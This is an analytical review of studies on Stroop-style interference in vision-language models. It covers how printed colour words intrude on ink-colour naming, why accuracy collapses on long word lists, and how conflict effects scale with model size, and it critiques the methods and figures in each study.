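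In a conditional analysis, Zhao and colleagues took the items that a model answered correctly when the question was typed, and measured how many became word intrusions when the question was moved into the picture. Across five open-weight models, the pooled rate was 51.9 percent (95 percent confidence interval 35.4 to 66.8). This is much better evidence of interference than the raw SHR, because the model had already named the ink color correctly on these items.

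Selecting items because a model got them right once can be misleading, though, since some of those answers may have been lucky, and lucky answers tend to go wrong on a second try even if nothing has changed. Zhao and colleagues report a temperature of 1, at which a model samples from its own probabilities, for the models they reached over the internet, but not for the open-weight models in this analysis. Still, the stable counts for DeepSeek-VL2 suggest that luck matters little. A lucky answer that failed the second time would also usually change to some other colour, not the one named by the word in the picture.

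The larger weakness is that there are only 14 to 23 items per model. If nearly all of them use ordinary ink colours, the models are also being compared on much the same small set of pictures. The 51.9 percent figure therefore shows that a model can give the word in place of a colour it can otherwise identify, but it is only a rough estimate of how often this would happen with other colours.

### Counting "blue" as an answer

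To remove the naming problem, Zhao and colleagues grouped the 59 colours into 11 basic families and rescored the answers, so that "blue" would count for any blue ink. They kept only the pairs in which the word and the ink belong to different families, which made up 83 percent of the sample. In the Embedded condition, average accuracy rose from 6.3 to 38.4 percent, while SHR rose only slightly, from 19.0 to 21.6 percent.

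The small change in SHR is the most informative part. A model that mistook the ink for a brownish colour would often answer "brown", which the broader scoring would count as an intrusion when the word was "Bronze". The rescoring turned only 2.6 percent of answers into intrusions, so almost all the intrusions repeat the exact word in the picture. A model that normally prefers basic terms is unlikely to arrive at a name like "verdigris" by misjudging a hue.

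But the averages are inconsistent with the rest of the paper. For the 15 models in the full tables, the mean Embedded SHR under template 1 is 49.7 percent on hard pairs, 39.3 percent on easy pairs and 44.5 percent overall. Leaving out 17 percent of the pairs can't reduce the overall mean to 19.0 percent, because it would still be about 33 percent even if every excluded answer had been a word intrusion.

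The six proprietary models alone average 19.7 percent, so the rescored table may cover only those, although its caption refers to an average across models. Adding the one model missing from the full tables could not explain the gap either. If so, the rescoring omits the open-weight models, which make most of the word intrusions. The rescoring also covers only the Embedded condition, so it can't show how much of the difference from Standard would remain under the broader scoring.

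### Near misses, and words that supply a name

The flipped images give a rough base rate for accidental matches between similar colours on hard pairs. SHR on flipped hard pairs is between 1.0 and 3.0 percent for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-VL2 and Qianfan-VL-8B. Some of these answers may still come from reading the flipped word, so the true rate of accidental matches could be lower.

The error rate on flipped words is far too low to explain the Embedded results. GPT-5.2's Embedded error rate of 25.0 percent is ten times its rate on flipped words. But the flipped-word rate is high enough that Qwen3-VL-8B, at 2.0 percent, and Gemma-3-4B, at 2.5 percent, show no clear interference on hard pairs in the Standard setting, where the question is typed. GPT-5.2, at 13.5 percent, does show interference there.

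Resemblance could also matter in a subtler way. A model that can't precisely name a reddish ink may answer with the printed name of another reddish colour because it roughly fits. The flipped images can't rule this out, because the model has to read the word for it to happen and flipping would prevent that.

GPT-4o's results fit this explanation. It gives the word on 47.0 percent of hard pairs, where the colours are similar, but on only 8.0 percent of easy ones. If the word overrode what the model saw, similarity shouldn't matter so much. For most of the proprietary models, a good part of the effect may come from the word supplying a name for a colour that the model sees roughly correctly. This is a milder error than ignoring the ink. The same explanation doesn't fit the open-weight models, because they give the word almost as often when it names a clearly different colour.

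### The word as an answer to the question

The Embedded image contains "What color is the text?" followed by a colour name, which looks like a question with its answer. The typed prompt asks the model to answer the question in the picture. A model that replies "bronze" may therefore be completing a familiar kind of document, like a worksheet or quiz card, rather than mistaking the word for its colour.

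The WCIT results don't distinguish this explanation from Stroop interference. Flipping or masking the word would disrupt its use as an answer as much as its meaning. Neutral words such as "Lamp" don't help either, because they can't answer a question about colour. Typing the question removes the layout along with the rest of the Embedded condition, so the lower SHR with typed questions fits both explanations.

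A few extra images would help to tell these explanations apart. An experimenter could keep the question in the picture but put the coloured word above it or in a far corner. Or the question could be about the colour of a border, with "Bronze" still printed below in denim. If the model answered "bronze" there too, the conflict between the word and its own ink could hardly be the cause. Until someone runs such a test, the Embedded results are stronger evidence that models copy printed words than that they show a Stroop effect in the human sense.

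### Warning the model

Zhao and colleagues tested three prompt changes on three open-weight models. In the first, they told the model to ignore the text's content and report only the ink colour. In the second, they asked it to identify the colour of the pixels, then the word, and then to report the colour. In the third, they warned it of "Stroop tricks" and told it to look only at physical appearance.

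The warning reduces SHR most for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 44.5 to 4.0 percent on easy pairs, a relative drop of 91 percent. But accuracy rises only from 0.5 to 3.0 percent, while other errors rise from 55.0 to 93.0 percent. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the warning mostly replaces one type of error with another and does not restore correct colour naming.

The scores don't fully support that conclusion. A model that followed the warning perfectly but called denim ink "blue" would get the same scores. Qwen3-VL-8B scored below 12 percent on the 59 colours with no text present, so a prompt probably couldn't raise its accuracy much above that. Scoring the answers given after the warning by colour family would show whether the model had recovered the right colour or had only stopped giving the wrong word.

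The baseline is also uncertain. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy in what should be the same condition is 0.5 percent in the comparison of prompts and 7.5 percent in the main results, although its SHR is 44.5 percent in both. Gemma-3-4B's SHR on hard pairs is 34.5 percent in one and 51.5 percent in the other. Discrepancies of this size make small gains impossible to interpret, including Qwen3-VL-8B's rise in accuracy from 0.5 to 3.0 percent. The fall in its SHR from 44.5 to 4.0 percent is too large for such discrepancies to explain.

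For Gemma-3-4B, the plain instruction to ignore the text works better than the warning. The instruction cuts SHR on easy pairs from 36.5 to 11.0 percent, while the warning cuts it only to 15.5 percent. This contradicts Zhao and colleagues' description of the warning as the strongest remedy for all three models. For InternVL3.5-8B, the same plain instruction cuts SHR from 66.0 to 14.0 percent. One clarifying sentence therefore removes most of the intrusions in two of the three models. This would be expected if the models had often misunderstood the task, but an instruction to ignore the word could also help a model that had understood it.

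A fourth remedy uses software to replace each piece of text in the image with a patch of that area's average colour. If the model answers differently for the original and patched images, the answer for the patched one counts. This reduced SHR by 5 to 20 percent. Zhao and colleagues attribute the small reduction to traces of the letters that the model could still detect, but their formula gives every pixel in the area the same value, which would leave no letters to detect. A different problem with the formula is that the average includes the white background between the strokes, so the patch is paler than the ink. Zhao and colleagues also propose a fine-tuning (further training) method but have yet to evaluate it properly.

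### Whether a word intrusion is a hallucination

The name "Stroop Hallucination Rate" presupposes that answering with the written word is a hallucination. In the first version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues define hallucination as output that is "fundamentally unfaithful to the visual input". *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines it as output not grounded in the visual input. If the word "bronze" is written in denim-colored letters, the answer "The text is bronze" is false and can be called a hallucination by either definition. It is an unusual one, though, because the word "bronze" does appear in the image.

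Khayatan and colleagues give clearer cases by asking models about objects that would fit a scene but were missing from it, such as the logo on a baseball cap when nobody in the photograph wore a cap. A model that describes the logo has invented details that appear in neither the picture nor the question. On photographs with human-checked object labels, LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised objects that were present 94.8 percent of the time, but it rejected the false assumption in questions like this only 6.3 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected it 64.8 percent of the time.

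In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to the Stroop task, because the wrong answer comes from the input. They asked three models how many objects were in an image and kept only the images that the model counted correctly. Then they asked the model to describe more objects than the image contained, such as four waterlilies when there were three. The models used the false number in roughly 20 to 40 percent of cases when the image had two to four objects, with the rate approaching 80 to 90 percent when there were more than four.

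Rudman and colleagues argue that this is hallucination, even though the number was in the prompt, because the request refers to objects "in the image" and the models go on to describe flowers that don't exist. Those descriptions distinguish their case from a word intrusion. A model that answers "bronze" has adopted a wrong word but hasn't added any detail to support it.

They also found that the models adopted the false number more often when they had been less confident of the true one, although the correlation was modest for two models (0.37 and 0.46) and only 0.1 for the third. This finding does apply to WCIT, which asks for colour names that models rarely use, so low confidence could help to explain why models so readily answer with the printed name. That explanation would also fit GPT-4o's results, since it lost no correct answers on the inks it can name.

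Other researchers describe similar errors as misplaced trust. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, paired images with false written descriptions and found what they call "blind faith in text". On general questions about photographs, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 28.7 percent, while Claude Sonnet's stayed about the same, at 66.9 and 68.2 percent. Unlike those descriptions, the word "Bronze" is not a statement about the image it appears in, so a model that answers "bronze" when asked for the ink color has not been misinformed.

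*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) shows that text doesn't always override the image. The researchers paired photographs with the wrong captions and asked models to report what was in either the photograph or the caption. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked about the caption, because they tended to report what was in the photograph. Most wrong answers named what was in the input the model hadn't been asked about.

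This reversed case suggests that "hallucination" may be the wrong word for these errors. If a photograph of a dog has the caption "cat" and the model says the caption reads "dog", few people would call the answer a hallucination. The model has accurately reported the wrong part of its input. A word intrusion is the same error in the other direction, so it would be odd to call only that one a hallucination. *HallusionBench* (2024), an earlier test of vision-language models, took its name from a blend of "hallucination" and "illusion". "Illusion" may suit these errors better, since an illusion starts from something that is really there.

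"Word intrusion" is a more accurate term than "hallucination" here. Looking for the model's answer in the input is a common-sense check for hallucination, but it would miss the "bronze" error because that word is in the input. The two errors also need different remedies. A model that invents a logo has to learn to say that there isn't one, while a model that answers "bronze" already has a colour to report and has to pick it over the word.

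## Lists of up to forty coloured words: the study by Patel, Wang and Fan

Each WCIT picture contains a single coloured word. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, put up to forty in one picture and asked models to name the ink colour of each. They posted a preprint in March 2025, and *PNAS Nexus* published the final version in June 2026. They argue that the transformer, the network design built on self-attention that nearly all current language models use, lacks executive control. In people, executive control means keeping to a goal and suppressing a habitual response that conflicts with it.

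The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on WCIT, where it never gave the distracting word on easy pairs when they typed the question. Those results suggest that GPT-4o can easily ignore a word's meaning when shown one word at a time, and a long list tests whether it can keep doing so.

### Two tasks and five kinds of list

According to Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, the models received each list as an image and had either to read the words or to name their colours. The lists had between 1 and 40 items and came in five kinds:

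| List | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | RED in red | Colour naming when reading gives the same answer |
| Incongruent | RED in blue | Colour naming when reading always gives a wrong answer |
| Mixed | RED in red, then GREEN in blue | Colour naming when reading works for only some items |
| Neutral | An office word in blue | Colour naming next to a readable word that names no colour |
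| X strings | XXX in blue | Colour naming with nothing to read |

Each X string had as many letters as a colour word, as heise online's *Stroop effect* explains, so the patches of colour were about the same size as in the other lists. The reading task shows whether a model can recognise the words and read the whole list in order.

Both models did almost perfectly on the X strings. So unfamiliar colour names, the biggest difficulty with WCIT, can't explain the errors on Patel and colleagues' other lists.

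Reading was also near-perfect whether or not the ink matched the word, according to the published abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*. The words disturbed colour naming much more than the colours disturbed reading, the same asymmetry Stroop found in his students.

Both models did better on neutral words than on incongruent ones, but heise online reports that the X strings were the only condition without errors. Any readable word may therefore reduce accuracy a little, and a rival colour name much more. Klein found the same order in people's card-naming times.

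### How accuracy falls

The next table covers lists in which every item is incongruent. Most of the percentages come from the journal's press release on EurekAlert!, *AI fails classic attention test*, but those for 20-word lists come from TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. Multiplying each percentage by the length of the list gives the average number of correct answers.

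| Words in the list | GPT-4o | Correct answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 4.6 | – | – |
| 10 | 57% | 5.7 | – | – |
| 20 | 22% | 4.4 | 76% | 15.2 |
| 40 | 15% | 6.0 | 24% | 9.6 |

GPT-4o names about five inks correctly on average, whether the list has ten, twenty or forty words. Its scores of 57, 22 and 15 percent are close to the 50, 25 and 12.5 percent that a model would get by naming the first five inks and then reading out the remaining words. But GPT-4o could also have produced these averages by naming nearly every colour on some lists and reading nearly every word on others. Accuracy at each position in the list would show which happened.

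Claude doesn't fit this pattern. It gets about 15 answers right on a list of 20 words but only about 10 on a list of 40, so the extra words must also have made it miss answers it would have got right on the shorter list. It already gets about a quarter of the answers wrong at 20 words, although the press release describes it as stable up to that length.

Dolan reports much lower accuracy for incongruent lists, with GPT-4o at 1 percent for both 20 and 40 words and Claude at 10 percent for 40. These figures are almost certainly for the incongruent items in mixed lists. According to the press release, accuracy on those items was near zero. Heise online also separates the two conditions, reporting just under 20 percent for 40 incongruent words and 0 percent for mixed lists of that length.

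The near-zero score is the better evidence that the models were reading the words instead of naming their colours. If the lists used five colours, as Stroop's did, a model that guessed at random would get about one item in five right. A model that gets almost none right must be making a consistent error, most likely giving the printed word as the answer. Dolan also reports that the models went back to reading the text when they failed.

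Mixed lists may be harder because a model writes the colour names one at a time, and each name becomes part of the input for the next. In a mixed list, unlike an all-incongruent one, some correct answers match the words in the picture. The answer so far therefore looks partly like someone reading the words aloud, and the model may continue that way. If so, word intrusions should be most common just after congruent items. People also show more interference, measured against congruent items, when a list contains many of them, usually because reading the word gives the right answer more often.

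### Whether the models lose their place

Another possible explanation for the collapse is that a model loses its place in a long list. If it skips the ninth word, for example, every later answer is off by one position and matches the correct colour only by chance.

The X strings are good evidence against this. A model that names forty coloured strings in order can find each item, see its colour and keep count up to forty. The strings are also nearly identical, so they should be harder to keep track of than a list of different words. GPT-4o's low score is also evidence against it. With five colours, five correct answers followed by 35 random guesses would average 12 out of 40, and GPT-4o got 6.

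But a model could still lose its place in a way that only happens with colour words. If it finds the next item partly by looking for its last answer in the picture, then after correctly saying "blue" for RED in blue ink, it may jump to the printed word BLUE further down and continue from there. This can't happen with X strings and office words, because no printed word matches the answer. The X condition rules out a general problem with long lists, but not this one. Checking whether each wrong answer is the word at that position or the ink colour of another item would show whether the model was reading the word or had lost its place. In mixed lists, the near-zero scores make reading the likelier explanation.

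Heise online reports that accuracy on congruent lists also drops at 40 words, although the published abstract still calls it excellent. Reading the words instead of naming their colours can't explain this drop, because a model doing that would have done as well as in the reading task. Something else may therefore also go wrong on the longest lists.

### No sign of growing control

People tend to handle a conflict better when they have just met one, an adjustment known as conflict adaptation. Rambler's *Искусственный интеллект провалил классический тест на внимание* describes the paper's comparison in terms of an "error detector" in the human brain that raises vigilance for the next word. On an all-incongruent list, every item can trigger the detector. Patel and colleagues interpret the models' falling accuracy as a failure to increase control as interference builds up.

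This evidence is indirect. Compared with a list of five words, a list of forty contains more conflicts, but it also makes the picture more crowded and the answer longer. A model could therefore adjust slightly after each conflict and still do worse overall. A better test would compare incongruent items that follow another incongruent item with ones that follow a congruent item, at the same position in lists of the same length.

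Patel and colleagues also describe a conversation from January 2025 in which they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a picture of ten incongruent words and no instructions. Claude recognised the Stroop test and listed each word with a colour, but got only 7 of the 10 colours right. They conclude that recognising the task isn't enough to engage whatever resolves the conflict between word and colour.

Seven correct answers out of ten in a single run is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent, so it doesn't show that Claude did worse without instructions. Claude also hadn't been asked to ignore the words, and it listed them, which put each distractor next to the colour in its answer. The run does show that a model can describe the trick and still be misled by it, as Gemini-3-Flash-Thinking was in one of Zhao and colleagues' reasoning traces.

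### The argument that the architecture is at fault

Pieced together from the abstract and Patel's interview with Dolan, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Language models have had far more training in reading words than in naming colours, so reading is their default response.
2. They can do both parts of the task, as the reading and X-string results show. The failure on incongruent lists must therefore lie in choosing between two available answers.
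3. People keep making this choice correctly through long lists, and the models don't.
4. People manage it because executive control gives the goal priority from the start and holds back the default response.
5. Transformers have no dedicated mechanism for this. Self-attention can give the word less weight, which Patel calls a "soft constraint", but it can't enforce the rule.
6. The failure therefore comes from the architecture, and general control of this kind won't emerge from larger models and more data alone.

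The first two premises are well supported, and the human comparison in the third is broadly right. TechRadar gives human accuracy as about 95 percent in tests lasting up to an hour, and Rambler mentions lists of up to 1,500 words. But some of the human advantage may come from eye movement, since a person looks at one word at a time and can put a finger under it, while a model has the whole picture in its input at every step.

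The fifth premise is much weaker. Cohen and colleagues' network reproduces the main human results, yet it too has only a soft constraint, since its word pathway stays weakly active during colour naming. If people had a hard constraint, the word wouldn't slow them down. Unlike a transformer, the network has units that carry the instruction, but a transformer can learn to do things without a separate part built for them. Transformers trained on working-memory tasks have learned to control which information they store and use, though only when the training rewarded it.

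These premises also do not explain why the fortieth word should be harder than the fifth. One possible reason is that self-attention divides a fixed total of attention among everything in the input. If one item is relevant and its score is higher than that of every other item by a margin *m*, its share of the attention among *n* items is e^*m* / (e^*m* + *n* − 1). With a margin of 3, the share is 83 percent for 5 items and 34 percent for 40.

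*Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* offers some evidence for this from a different task, the N-back, which asks whether the current item matches the one *N* steps earlier. Transformers trained on it got worse as *N* increased, and their attention became more spread out. On a Stroop list, weaker attention to the right patch of ink could lead a model to answer with the word instead of the colour. This can't be the whole explanation, because forty X strings would spread attention just as thinly, and the models named their colours almost perfectly.

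The formula doesn't set a fixed limit either. With a margin of 6 instead of 3, the relevant item keeps 91 percent of the attention among 40 items. Training determines the margin, so even a failure that arises through self-attention need not occur in every transformer.

This is the main gap in the sixth premise. All the models that Patel and colleagues tested are transformers, but they were also trained far more on reading than on naming colours, so the results can't separate the two causes. To attribute the collapse to the architecture, one would have to train a different kind of network on the same data and find that it kept its accuracy on long lists, or train a transformer extensively on the task and find that its accuracy still collapsed.

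### What more training would prove

"We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task," Patel told Dolan, adding that with more training data they could probably handle longer lists reliably. This is hard to reconcile with the published abstract, which describes transformer attention as "fundamentally limited" in its capacity to resolve conflict over long contexts.

He answers that a model trained this way would have learned, through exposure, a form of control specific to the task, and that people have a general form that doesn't depend on heavy training. This distinction is reasonable, but a single task can't test it, however long the lists are, because general control means doing well on conflicts one hasn't practised. The obvious next step would be to train a model on coloured words and then test it on a different conflict, such as oddly coloured objects. People would make an interesting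 comparison, since practice with coloured words didn't carry over to such objects in the study that MacLeod reviewed.

Patel also says that few other tasks pit such a strong default response against the instruction. If so, the collapse may matter little outside the Stroop task. Yet he calls executive control essential for following instructions through long, complex interactions. These results would support that claim only if the same weakness appeared with milder conflicts, which tests with coloured words alone can't establish.

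### Writing code, reasoning and splitting the list

TechRadar reports that GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode can also solve the task perfectly by writing and running a program. Such a program can read the colour values straight from the pixels. Patel told Dolan that some models do not always use code, but tend to get everything right when they do.

He doesn't count this as success, because he thinks any method that avoids suppressing the word, including step-by-step reasoning and code, defeats the purpose of the test. He points out that people can also cheat by blurring their vision so that they can't read the words.

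This is a fair reply where code is concerned. Checking pixel values with a program involves no conflict between word and colour, so a perfect score isn't evidence that the model can resolve one. The score is still evidence of what the whole system can do, which matters more to someone who only needs the colours. Deciding to use a tool because a first response is unreliable also looks rather like goal-directed control, even if it isn't the kind that the Stroop task measures.

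Step-by-step reasoning differs from using code, and Patel seems too quick to group them together. A model that writes "item 7: the word is RED, the ink is blue" has taken the colour from the same picture, with the word still competing. It has made the conflict explicit and then resolved it. This doesn't always work, since Claude still made three mistakes out of ten, but when it does, the model doesn't seem to have avoided the conflict.

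Splitting the list would be a simpler test. At its five-word accuracy of 91 percent, GPT-4o would get about 36 of 40 words right if it saw them in eight separate pictures, compared with 6 when it sees them all at once. Every word would still conflict with its ink colour. The model can evidently resolve most of these conflicts when it sees only a few words at a time, but it fails to keep doing so over a long list. That is a narrower failure than lacking executive control altogether, though Patel's definition of executive control includes keeping to a goal over time.

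### Newer models

Readers on Reddit criticised the paper for testing GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were leading models when the study began but not when the paper appeared. TechRadar points out that the paper also includes September 2025 tests of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Patel and colleagues describe the improvement over the earlier models as "slight", though they used a smaller sample for the newer ones.

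For the newer models, the press release says only that the results were similar. Neuroscience News claims in its own question-and-answer section that all three fell to near 0 percent accuracy on the incongruent items in mixed lists. The press release gives that figure before it discusses the newer models, so it is safer to attribute it to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Models from three companies failed in a similar way, so the cause is probably not a quirk of one product. But all three models are more than a year old, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the lists on models released in 2026. WCIT includes newer commercial models, but it uses pictures of single words, so it can't show whether performance still collapses on long lists. A rerun would need to report separate scores with code switched on and off, because a model that only sometimes writes a program would otherwise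 get an average that describes neither method.

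## Conflict tasks given to many vision-language models

Patel and colleagues tested five large commercial models and concluded that scale alone won't produce general executive control. In *Machine Psychophysics*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 108 vision-language models and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They think a limited form of human-like executive function may already have emerged.

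The study exists in two versions with different data. The conference abstract covers 108 models, three tasks and 2,220 items. A longer version adds tasks with photographs but lists only 47 models. It mainly argues that larger models resolve conflicts better.

### Standard and squared items

In the standard Stroop task, the model picks the ink colour from two options, such as red and blue for the word RED in blue ink, so a model that guesses gets half the items right. Luo and colleagues used seven common colours, which means the model never has to come up with a name like "denim", whereas in WCIT it does.

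The other two tasks are versions of the flanker task, one with letters and one with digits. In the letter version, the model has to name the middle letter of a row such as KKHKK. In a congruent row, all the letters are the same. Because the target and the distractors are both letters, a general bias toward reading text over processing other visual information can't explain an error.

Each task also has a "squared" version, in which the answer options contain a conflict too. Burgoyne, Tsukahara and colleagues (2023), in *Nature and measurement of attention control*, designed these versions for people. The classic tasks slow nearly everyone by a similar amount, so they are poor at telling individuals apart. The squared tasks take 90 seconds each and gave much more consistent scores.

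The model has to choose the option whose word names the target's ink colour. If the target is RED in blue ink, and the options are BLUE in red ink and RED in blue ink, the correct answer is BLUE in red ink. The model has to ignore the target's word and the options' ink colours. In the squared flanker task, it has to choose the row whose middle letter matches the outer letters of the target. For KKHKK, the answer is HHKHH.

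Squared items come in four kinds, because the target and the options can each be congruent or incongruent. The table shows how a model would do on the Stroop version if it followed the correct rule or one of three wrong ones.

| Rule | Both congruent | Only options incongruent | Only target incongruent | Both incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match target's ink to option's word (correct) | right | right | right | right |
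| Match word to word | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Match ink to ink | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Match target's word to option's ink | right | wrong | wrong | right |

A model that fails when both are incongruent may be reading the word when it should look at the ink, or the reverse. Only the two middle columns can distinguish these errors.

### How far accuracy drops

Luo and colleagues report in their conference abstract that accuracy was significantly lower on incongruent items in all three standard tasks. The t-values, which divide the average drop by its standard error, were 8.99 for Stroop, 17.88 for letters and 16.85 for digits. These values leave little doubt that the drops are real, but they don't show how many percentage points accuracy fell.

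The longer version does give percentages:

| Task | Standard (congruent / incongruent) | Squared (congruent / incongruent) |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop, naming the colour | 96.8 / 93.1 | 59.1 / 36.6 |
| Flanker, letters | 87.3 / 86.0 | 56.4 / 32.9 |
| Flanker, digits | 85.9 / 82.4 | 57.8 / 34.4 |
| Photograph with a word laid over it | 97.7 / 81.3 | 71.9 / 26.5 |
| Object with text worked into its surface | 86.4 / 85.1 | 64.3 / 37.2 |
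| Picture with a label for its style or mood | 97.1 / 56.2 | 73.7 / 33.7 |
| Scene that conflicts with general knowledge | 95.1 / 69.4 | 68.2 / 49.9 |

The drop in the standard Stroop task is only 3.7 points and not statistically significant. Drops are much larger with photographs, such as a picture of oranges with the word "apple" over it. A sentence printed below the picture causes about as large a drop as a word on top. The largest drop in the standard tasks comes from labels such as "plain" on a fancy cake. Whether a cake is fancy is partly a matter of opinion, so a model's own answer may be less certain and the label may change it more easily. In the last row, the distractor is the picture instead of the text. For example, a model shown a giraffe in the ocean must ignore the picture and use prior knowledge to name the giraffe's natural habitat.

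These drops compare incongruent with congruent items, so they include any help from a matching label. The items with text worked into objects allow a rough estimate of that help. Whether this text is true or false makes almost no difference to accuracy, perhaps because the models often fail to read it. If the models' accuracy without useful text is about 86 percent, more than half of the drop for words laid over photographs would be facilitation. But this is only a guess, because the two sets use different pictures. The researchers made the objects with text from pictures that had no label, which would have been ideal neutral items.

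The text and table of the longer version are also inconsistent. The text reports an overall fall from 85.2 to 56.7 percent on standard tasks, but no weighting of the table's results can produce both figures. The text also reports drops of 43 to 45 points for flanker-style conflicts, while the table shows drops of 1.3 and 3.5 points.

Parts of the text probably describe an earlier set of models. The t-value and p-value for the overall drop (13.981 and 3.6 × 10⁻²⁵) fit a comparison of 100 pairs, as do those for the squared tasks, and 100 is far more than 47 models and close to the abstract's 108. Large flanker drops would also match the abstract, where the flanker tasks had the highest t-values. The stated total of 4,410 items covers only the picture tasks, and adding the listed Stroop and flanker items brings it to 7,142.

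If this explanation is right, the average drop depends heavily on which models were included. The table probably describes the 47 models better than the average does, and it shows very little interference from a single colour word.

### Reading the word and ignoring the colour

The researchers also reversed some tasks, using the same pictures but asking the model to read the word and ignore the colour or object. They called a model balanced if its accuracy in the two directions differed by less than five points.

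With colour words, 37 of 43 models were balanced and four were clearly better at reading. With objects, 35 of 47 were better at reading, and average accuracy was 82.0 percent for the text and 72.1 percent for the object.

The colour-word result looks unlike the asymmetry Stroop found in his students, but the human asymmetry is mainly in speed. His students left so few mistakes uncorrected that the five-point rule would class them as balanced too. In the longer version's table, the models average about 95 percent in both directions, which leaves little room for a gap. Token probabilities would be a more sensitive test.

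These models got 93.1 percent of the incongruent colour-naming items right, which rules out the simplest version of the claim that models prefer reading. In WCIT, however, many open-weight models gave the written word on more than half of the items when the question was in the picture. This may be because WCIT asks for rare colour names without offering any options. If so, reading seems to be a fallback when a model can't readily produce a good colour name, rather than a fixed habit.

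The object task fits this idea but doesn't prove it. Recognising an object may be harder than reading a large printed word even when nothing conflicts, so a model could do better on the text without preferring it. Accuracy on the same photographs with no text would show how much of the ten-point gap comes from conflict.

### What "increasing computation" means

The researchers use "more computation" to mean more parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. They don't give any model extra time or steps. They plot accuracy against the logarithm of the parameter count for open models with between 1 billion and 110 billion parameters.

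In the standard tasks, small models do much worse on incongruent than on congruent items, while large ones do about equally well on both. This is the main evidence for the claim that computation resolves conflict. But larger models often differ in other ways, such as their training data and image encoders. Parameter count is also only a rough measure of computation, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A fairer test would compare several sizes of one model trained on the same data.

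Results differ on the squared tasks, where small models score about 50 percent on both congruent and incongruent items, as they would by guessing. Large models score above chance on congruent items but below chance on incongruent ones, so the models with more parameters are less accurate on the hardest items.

The researchers had predicted this. They argue that a conflict can mislead a model only if the model has processed the item to some extent, so a score below chance is a sign of such processing. They expect a model relying on a superficial shortcut to improve steadily with size instead.

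A shortcut would produce exactly the observed pattern, so this conclusion doesn't follow. When the target is RED in blue ink and both target and options are incongruent, the wrong option is also RED in blue ink, an exact copy of the target. The same is true of KKHKK in the squared flanker task. When everything is congruent, the exact copy is the right answer. A model that picks the identical picture would therefore score 100 percent on fully congruent items and zero on fully incongruent ones. A small model that can't compare the pictures reliably would guess.

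This objection assumes that each item uses only two colours. The human version does, since *Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour* describes every target and option as the word RED or BLUE shown in red or blue. The numbers in the conference abstract fit the same design, because seven colours make 42 ordered pairs, and swapping the positions of the two options gives the 84 items that Luo and colleagues list for each kind.

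The averages also raise doubts about whether the models understood the rule. Across congruent and incongruent items combined, they got 48 percent of the squared Stroop items right, 46 percent with digits and 45 percent with letters, all slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The items where only the target or only the options are incongruent would help test this, because neither option is then a copy of the target. The abstract reports significant differences between nearly all of the four conditions, including these two, so the models weren't all guessing. Reporting accuracy on each condition by model size would show which rule the large models follow.

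The longer version draws the broad conclusion that control can emerge from ordinary training, without special parts like the task demand units in Cohen and colleagues' network. That seems right for a single coloured word and two options, and it weakens Patel and colleagues' argument that the transformer architecture is to blame. But it doesn't explain why accuracy collapses on long lists. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-4o, which did well on the standard tasks, still had trouble with the squared ones.

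### Model size and human time pressure

The proposed parallel with people comes from *The forced‑response method* (Lee, Sellers and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 126 people did a flanker task, in which the middle arrow pointed either the same way as its neighbours or the opposite way. Each person had to respond exactly two seconds after the trial began. The arrows appeared at an unpredictable moment in the final second before that, so the experimenters could control how long people had to process them.

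People guessed when they had less than about 200 milliseconds to respond. Between 236 and 415 milliseconds, their accuracy on incongruent items fell below 50 percent and was lowest at 367 milliseconds. They had evidently begun to respond to the outer arrows before they could suppress that response. By 750 milliseconds, their accuracy had recovered to 91.2 percent on incongruent items, compared with 96.4 percent on congruent ones.

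The longer version treats parameter count as the counterpart of processing time. On squared items, small models would resemble people who have had no time to look, and large models would resemble people at the lowest point of the dip. The recovery would appear on the standard tasks. The researchers therefore combine two tasks of different difficulty to get the full curve, whereas people went through all three stages on the same arrows. Large models don't recover on any squared task, and the researchers acknowledge that even the largest don't fully resolve these conflicts.

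Time and size are also different kinds of resource. A person knows the same things after 300 milliseconds as after 700, but a model with 1 billion parameters has learned different things from one with 110 billion. In a reply with the same main title, *The forced-response method*, Poth and Krause (2025) suggest that urgency itself may put people in a special state, with higher arousal and both responses prepared in advance. Changing a model's parameter count has no obvious equivalent effect.

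The resemblance is therefore mostly in the shape of the curves, and the exact-copy shortcut could produce that shape in the models. A closer comparison would use the same model and items throughout and vary only how much reasoning the model may write before it answers. The parallel with human processing time would be much stronger if accuracy on incongruent items started at chance, fell below it and then recovered as the reasoning limit increased.

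*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* provides better evidence of a human-like pattern. The behavior of 12 of 13 models was consistent with doing better on a conflicting Stroop item when the previous item also conflicted. Lee and colleagues found the same kind of adjustment in people, and it can be measured within a single model, without using model size as a stand-in for time.

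## Where inside a vision-language model the word prevails over the colour

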